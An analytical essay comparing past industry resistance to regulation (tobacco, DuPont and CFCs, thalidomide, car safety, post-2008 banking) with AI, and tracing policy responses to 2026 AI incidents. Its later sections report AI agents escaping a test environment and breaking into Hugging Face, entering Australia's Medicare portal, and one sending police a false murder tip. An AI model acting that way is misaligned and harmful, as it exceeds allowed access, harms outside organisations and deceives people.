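Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies to recommend binding rules for contacts between officials and industry, protection for academic research, and public campaigns that combine protests, lawsuits and lobbying. They cite a review that found strong evidence that climate activism can change public opinion and media coverage, but only moderate evidence that it can affect how people vote. They admit that campaigns against the older industries often fell short.

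The rule on contacts between officials and industry comes from tobacco control, where a World Health Organization treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. It would be hard to copy exactly for AI. A health ministry can find out whether smoking kills people without a cigarette company's help, but a government that wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's cooperation. Officials would therefore still have to meet developers, though they could publish records of the meetings.

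### Where AI is different

Several heads of AI companies publicly describe the dangers of their products, whereas in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The AI executives' openness weakens resistance to regulation, because a developer cannot easily call the risk imaginary when its competitors' chief executives keep warning about it. But a company can accept that a danger exists and still oppose each proposed remedy. Tobacco companies professed concern for public health in the Frank Statement of 1954 and went on to oppose regulation.

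The gravest harms from AI are forecasts, which strengthens resistance to regulation. Researchers could show that smoking was dangerous by counting lung cancers among smokers and non-smokers. Nobody can count the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened, so any proof a company demands would arrive too late to prevent it. Climate change was also a forecast at first, but scientists could check it against each year's temperatures. When the EPA regulated leaded petrol, it read the Clean Air Act as allowing it to act without irrefutable proof of harm, and the appeals court agreed in 1976. Legislators could write the same standard into an AI law.

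Disagreement among AI companies weakens their resistance to regulation. Tobacco companies opposed regulation together for decades. The Global Climate Coalition lost influence after BP, Shell and Ford left in the late 1990s. AI companies have been divided from the start, with Anthropic funding one side of the political fight and OpenAI's president funding the other. Such splits give legislators allies and technical advice from inside the industry, though they don't guarantee a good law. When Philip Morris supported federal regulation of cigarettes in 2009, smaller rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect its leading brand, Marlboro.

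Governments want advanced AI for their own security, which strengthens resistance to regulation. They had reasons to protect the older industries too. States earned tax from cigarettes, and opponents of the lead rule argued that it would worsen the oil shortage of 1973. But officials did not see tobacco as a source of military advantage over rival states. Birhane and colleagues add that governments already depend heavily on technology companies' infrastructure. This is probably the most important of the four differences, because governments would still have a reason to avoid strict rules even if every company stopped opposing them. Security concerns could instead lead governments to support strict rules if officials came to see poorly controlled models as a threat.

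### Industries that resisted and turned out to be right

Tobacco, leaded petrol and fossil fuels turned out to do great harm, so people remember how the companies that sold them fought regulation. Companies also resist rules on products that turn out to be safe, but people soon forget those disputes. In 1977, for example, the US government proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused cancer in rats. The industry campaigned against the ban, and Congress suspended it. Scientists later found that the process that caused the rats' cancers does not occur in people, and in 2000 the government removed saccharin from its list of suspected causes of cancer.

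Suppose critics accuse 100 industries of causing serious harm, and 20 of them do. If 18 of the harmful industries and 64 of the 80 harmless ones resist regulation, then 18 of the 82 that resist (22%) are harmful, barely more than the 20% among all the accused industries. Someone who studied only those 18 would find resistance and harm together every time, and might wrongly conclude that resistance is a sign of harm.

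False alarms may be rarer than this example assumes. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted against a harmless product or activity, and reported in 2013 that only four were false alarms. But they started from the critics' examples, which may not be typical, and their count excludes warnings that regulators rightly ignored.

Hiding evidence is a better sign of harm than resisting regulation. Suppose that 20 of 100 industries are harmful, and that 15 of those 20 hid what their own scientists had found, compared with only 4 of the 80 harmless ones. Then 15 of the 19 industries that hid findings (79%) would be harmful. In the tobacco and oil cases, the most damaging evidence was the gap between what companies knew and what they told the public. AI companies' opposition to a rule is weak evidence that their products are dangerous. Internal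 test results that contradicted their public claims would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders would need access to those results to check.

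## What ended resistance in other industries, and the AI incidents of 2026

Tobacco, lead and oil companies put off binding rules for decades. In other industries resistance has ended sooner, sometimes because a company found it could profit from a rule, and sometimes because a disaster or scandal made it risky for politicians to side with the industry. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems in several incidents that may count as focusing events. Four older cases help in judging the response to these incidents.

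### How DuPont came to support limits on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, disputed the theory but promised to stop making CFCs if reliable evidence showed that they threatened health.

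The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, when other propellants were already available. The CFCs in refrigerators had no ready substitute. DuPont looked for one but cut back its research around 1980, because the new chemicals would cost several times as much and nobody would buy them unless a rule required it. It also joined an industry alliance that lobbied against further limits.

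Suppose a producer earns $50 million a year from CFCs. If only it switches to a more expensive substitute, its customers buy CFCs from its rivals and it earns nothing. If every producer has to switch, customers buy less but pay more, and it earns $80 million. This producer will therefore oppose switching alone but support a ban that applies to every producer.

In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1986, before anyone had established the cause, DuPont and the alliance endorsed an international limit on CFC production. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A year later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

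DuPont still refused to give up CFCs entirely. In early March 1988, after three senators reminded it of its old promise, it told them that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also fallen over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont changed sides because it expected to gain from a market in substitutes. This explains the 1986 change well, since that change came before the strongest evidence, but it explains the timing of the second change less well, because DuPont's commercial prospects can hardly have changed much in three weeks. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. A frontier developer that gave up its most capable models would lose a far larger share of its revenue, and it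 has no substitute to sell at a higher price.

### Why other countries joined the Montreal Protocol

Economist Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) cites American government estimates that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it over $3.5 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The same cuts would have brought the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country had acted, so it had no need to wait for others.

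Many countries had less to gain from joining the Montreal Protocol, and CFC factories could have moved to any that stayed out. The protocol therefore required members to stop trading CFCs, and some products that contained them, with non-members. Barrett argued that these limits changed countries' incentives.

Suppose ten countries must each decide whether to join. Joining costs a country $3 billion, and each member's cuts benefit every country, including that member, by $1 billion. Suppose also that trade limits cost a member and an outsider $0.5 billion each. The table shows one country's net gain in billions of dollars.

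| Other countries that join | Join, no trade limits | Stay out, no trade limits | Join, trade limits | Stay out, trade limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −6.5 | 0 |

Without trade limits, a country always does better by staying out, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. With trade limits, a country does better by joining once seven others have joined, and the game becomes a trust dilemma with ten players. But the first to join would do worse than before. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it restricted. In 1990 members also set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. China and India joined soon afterwards, and every member of the United Nations has now joined.

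Governments could copy this for AI by selling advanced chips only to countries that accept common safety rules. The threat would be weak against a country that could make its own chips and had a large home market for its models.

### Thalidomide and a stalled drug bill

In 1961, American law required drug companies to show that a new medicine was safe, but not that it worked. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee proposed a bill that year to require proof of both. It would also have made companies license their patents to competitors after three years, which would have lowered prices. The industry opposed the bill. In June 1962, officials and other senators met without Kefauver and removed much of what he wanted from it.

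On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused for more than a year to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies abroad. The company that wanted to sell it had already given American doctors more than two million tablets to try on patients. Congress passed a strengthened drug bill without a dissenting vote, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

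The thalidomide disaster does not explain the contents of the new law, which required proof that drugs work because Kefauver's bill already did. Thalidomide's problem was safety, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the old rules. The law also made companies tell patients when a drug was experimental, and ended a rule that let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not object in time, but it left out Kefauver's patent clause. Voters were now watching patient protection, so the industry gave way on it, but kept its prices because the scandal had not involved them.

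### General Motors and the car safety law

Road accidents killed nearly 50,000 Americans in 1965, but in separate crashes, and carmakers mostly blamed drivers. That November Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused the companies of selling cars they could have made safer. General Motors hired detectives, who followed Nader and asked his acquaintances about his private life. The company admitted the investigation in March 1966, and its president apologised to him at a televised Senate hearing.

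The companies had offered to set voluntary standards. Congress instead gave the government power to set binding ones, again without a dissenting vote, and President Johnson signed the law on 9 September. General Motors' blunder probably made the law stronger, but efforts to pass one were already under way. The Senate had held hearings on car safety in 1965, and Johnson had asked Congress for a law a week before the company admitted what it had done.

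The car industry kept resisting after the statute passed. Around 1970, regulators began trying to require automatic crash protection for people in cars, but after years of lawsuits and reversals, front airbags became compulsory in all new cars only with the 1998 models.

### Banking rules after 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act in July 2010. The act imposed stricter supervision on banks with over $50 billion in assets. Internationally, regulators agreed on the Basel III rules, which required banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money so that they could absorb larger losses.

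Banks kept lobbying after the public lost interest. In 2014 Congress used a spending bill to repeal one of the act's limits on derivatives trading. In 2018 it raised the threshold for the strictest supervision to $250 billion in assets, which exempted most medium-sized banks. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold, failed in March 2023 with about $200 billion in assets. In its review, the Federal Reserve, the central bank, blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers and slow supervisors, but also found that the looser rules had made supervision less effective.

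Most of the post-crisis system of bank regulation survived. The bankers' experience is still a warning to supporters of AI rules, because the kind of small group Olson described, with a large stake in the outcome, will still be lobbying after voters have moved on.

### When a crisis leads to lasting rules

Wilkinson and colleagues think that international AI rules may have to wait for a crisis, but they don't think a crisis is enough. They say four things decide whether a crisis leads to lasting rules: whether people see it as a shared threat, whether somebody has authority to respond that others accept, whether there are institutions to act through, and whether the main actors' interests align for long enough. They then compare three crises.

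| Crisis | Harm | What followed | How the paper explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Over $2 trillion in lost asset value | Dodd–Frank, Basel III and a stronger body to monitor world finance | All major economies suffered at once; experts understood the cause; central banks could act quickly |
| WannaCry, 2017, malicious software that locked computers and demanded payment | Over 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day; £92 million in costs to Britain's health service | Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks; few new international rules | A new British agency had technical authority, but no international body had a mandate |
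| COVID-19 | Over 7 million recorded deaths | Little lasting international machinery | Governments disputed its origin, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines; the World Health Organization could not enforce anything |

Wilkinson and colleagues use COVID-19 as a cautionary case. The pandemic harmed every major power and was impossible to ignore, yet governments improvised separate responses. They conclude that a crisis with a disputed cause, in which countries can blame each other, is among the least likely to produce cooperation. An AI disaster could easily be such a crisis, since investigators might struggle to show whether a model had malfunctioned or a hostile state had misused it.

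The paper therefore recommends that governments draft agreements in advance. Its example is a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol that limits hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. An American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. Kefauver's bill supports this advice.

Three crises are too few to show which of the four conditions matters most, and they were chosen with their outcomes already known. Some of the conditions probably apply only to treaties. Congress, for example, changed American drug law after thalidomide without needing China or the Soviet Union to share the harm.

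### Hasty and symbolic rules

Legislators who act during a scandal have little time to check whether a rule will work. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that new drugs reaching the American market had fallen from about 42 a year before the 1962 law to 16 a year after it. He argued that patients had lost more from missing treatments than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the fall had begun before 1962 and that many of the missing drugs would have had little value.

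Auditing is a closer parallel to AI. In 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act within weeks of the second scandal. The act created a regulator for auditors and barred them from selling many other services to companies they audited. Roberta Romano, a law professor, argued in 2005 that existing research gave little support for several of its main provisions, which Congress had taken from proposals already in circulation. In a 2014 review, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan found signs that financial reporting had improved and that compliance costs had fallen over time, but could not establish how much of the improvement was due to the act.

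Having drafts ready, as Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, reduces haste but doesn't guarantee a good law, since a weak proposal can pass in a crisis simply because it was already written.

Other laws change very little. A politician who wants credit for responding can vote for a law that describes the problem, sets up a committee and leaves companies free to carry on as before. Voters may then think the government has dealt with the danger, and supporters of a stronger rule lose their chance to pass it. Readers can recognize a weak law by checking what it requires someone to do, by when, and what happens if they don't.

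### AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

AI agents are models that can take actions, such as running programs or using websites, over many steps without a person directing each one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests.

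In September OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had entered a government health website in June. The agent had been looking for information on public health spending when it got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters. OpenAI said the intrusion was unintentional and that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites, and that one sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder.

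These incidents made a predicted danger visible, and the developers admitted to them, so there was little dispute about the cause. But most of the known harm was unauthorised access to computers, which produced no photographs like those of the children thalidomide injured.

### What followed by December

The table covers the main official responses and OpenAI's change of position.

| Response | Under way before July? | Does it bind developers? | Who opposed it? |
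|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes, legislators had introduced both in early 2025 | No, they regulate auditors | A software trade group |
| OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules | Partly, since it had proposed licences in 2023 and later turned against them | No | President Trump favours self-policing |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Unclear, it began in the summer | They must answer subpoenas, but have no new safety duties | No public opponent of note |
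| Senate inquiry into OpenAI | No | No | No public opponent of note |
| Bills in Congress | Partly, a draft with audits appeared in June | Not unless Congress passes one | Trump resists anything that could slow the industry |
| Australia's planned AI law | Unclear, but the breach prompted the review behind its reporting duty | Not yet | OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a duty to report incidents |

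California acted first. Its legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*), and Governor Newsom signed the two audit laws on 9 September. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said the industry could not "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

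Under California's AB 1405 and SB 813, a developer can still do business in the state without an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. AB 1405 requires auditors to register from January 2029 and bars them from auditing a company in which they have a financial interest. SB 813 adds a voluntary, state-approved class of auditor. Some developers will probably choose to have an audit, since it may help them defend against lawsuits over harm.

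The Business Software Alliance opposed both bills because it feared that California would create standards inconsistent with national ones, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The bills predate the breach and a developer can ignore them, so they are weak evidence that the incidents overcame resistance.

An order that Newsom signed on 18 September is more likely to have resulted from the incidents. It brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year and called for expert advice on strengthening the state's existing rules. It also raised the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier companies and of a government-verified "kill switch" for AI, but the state would probably need a new law to make either binding on developers.

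On 30 September, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the FTC was investigating the two companies. Two weeks later the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry could end in an order against one of the companies, but the FTC would be applying existing law on deceptive or unfair conduct, not setting a standard for AI agents. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

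In June, before the breach, the White House had asked for voluntary government review of new frontier models (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In the autumn it relied on the voluntary accord, and on 3 December officials and the companies set an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

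### How far the incidents changed Congress

Congress had passed no law on frontier developers by early December, but members were proposing much stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated and would let the government block dangerous ones.

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent auditors and sets no binding federal safety standard.
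- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, set safety standards, and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. In June, even the bill that offered audits had proposed freezing state rules in return. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had gone further with a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed, according to Crowell & Moring.

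The Democrats also won both chambers of Congress between June and December, so nobody can separate the effect of the incidents from that of the election. The bills face the same obstacles as before. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Kennedy and Johnson wanted the laws they signed, whereas AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

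It is too early to conclude that the incidents failed to produce a federal law. The drug law came three months after the *Washington Post* story and the car safety law six months after General Motors' admission, but Dodd–Frank took 22 months from the fall of Lehman Brothers, and the Montreal Protocol took 28 months from the news of the Antarctic ozone hole. Five months had passed since the Hugging Face breach. However, these four cases cannot be used to estimate how likely a law is, because they include only scandals that led to new rules.

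A scandal over chips had a quicker effect. In November Nvidia was criticised for its ties to Megaspeed, a customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Lau and colleagues report that this strengthened a push for tighter export controls in the annual defence bill, which the leaders of both parties in the House supported. Many members already wanted such controls, and the rivalry with China was a reason to adopt them. That rivalry is also an argument against slowing American developers, so rules prompted by a safety scandal face more resistance.

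### Whether OpenAI has changed sides

On the day Newsom signed the audit laws, OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. The request resembles DuPont's 1986 statement. After bad news about their products, both companies asked for a rule that would also bind their competitors.

DuPont was still refusing to stop making CFCs eighteen months after it endorsed an international limit, which is a reason for caution. A company gives up little by asking for a rule in general terms or by supporting audit laws that don't require it to be audited. OpenAI would give much stronger evidence if it backed a bill such as the MONITOR Act, which would let the government stop it from releasing a model, and kept backing it while Congress settled the details. OpenAI could also gain from a national law that replaced stricter state laws, though none of the three December bills would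 do that.

### Australia's reporting duty

Australia's government went furthest in tying a new rule to an incident. By late September it was considering mandatory reporting of AI breaches under laws due to start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. ČT24 reports that he also promised a regulator that could test models and impose heavy fines.

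The Reuters headline *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents a duty to report as settled, but the review's recommendation asks the government to "consider" one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, and the dispute over its details is still to come.

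A reporting duty has a modest cost, but it matters because an incident can become a focusing event only if people hear about it. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August, two months after it happened, and told Australia in September. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such cases. California already requires developers to report critical incidents, but its law covers a loss of control mainly when somebody dies or is injured, which leaves out an intrusion into a government website that physically harms nobody.
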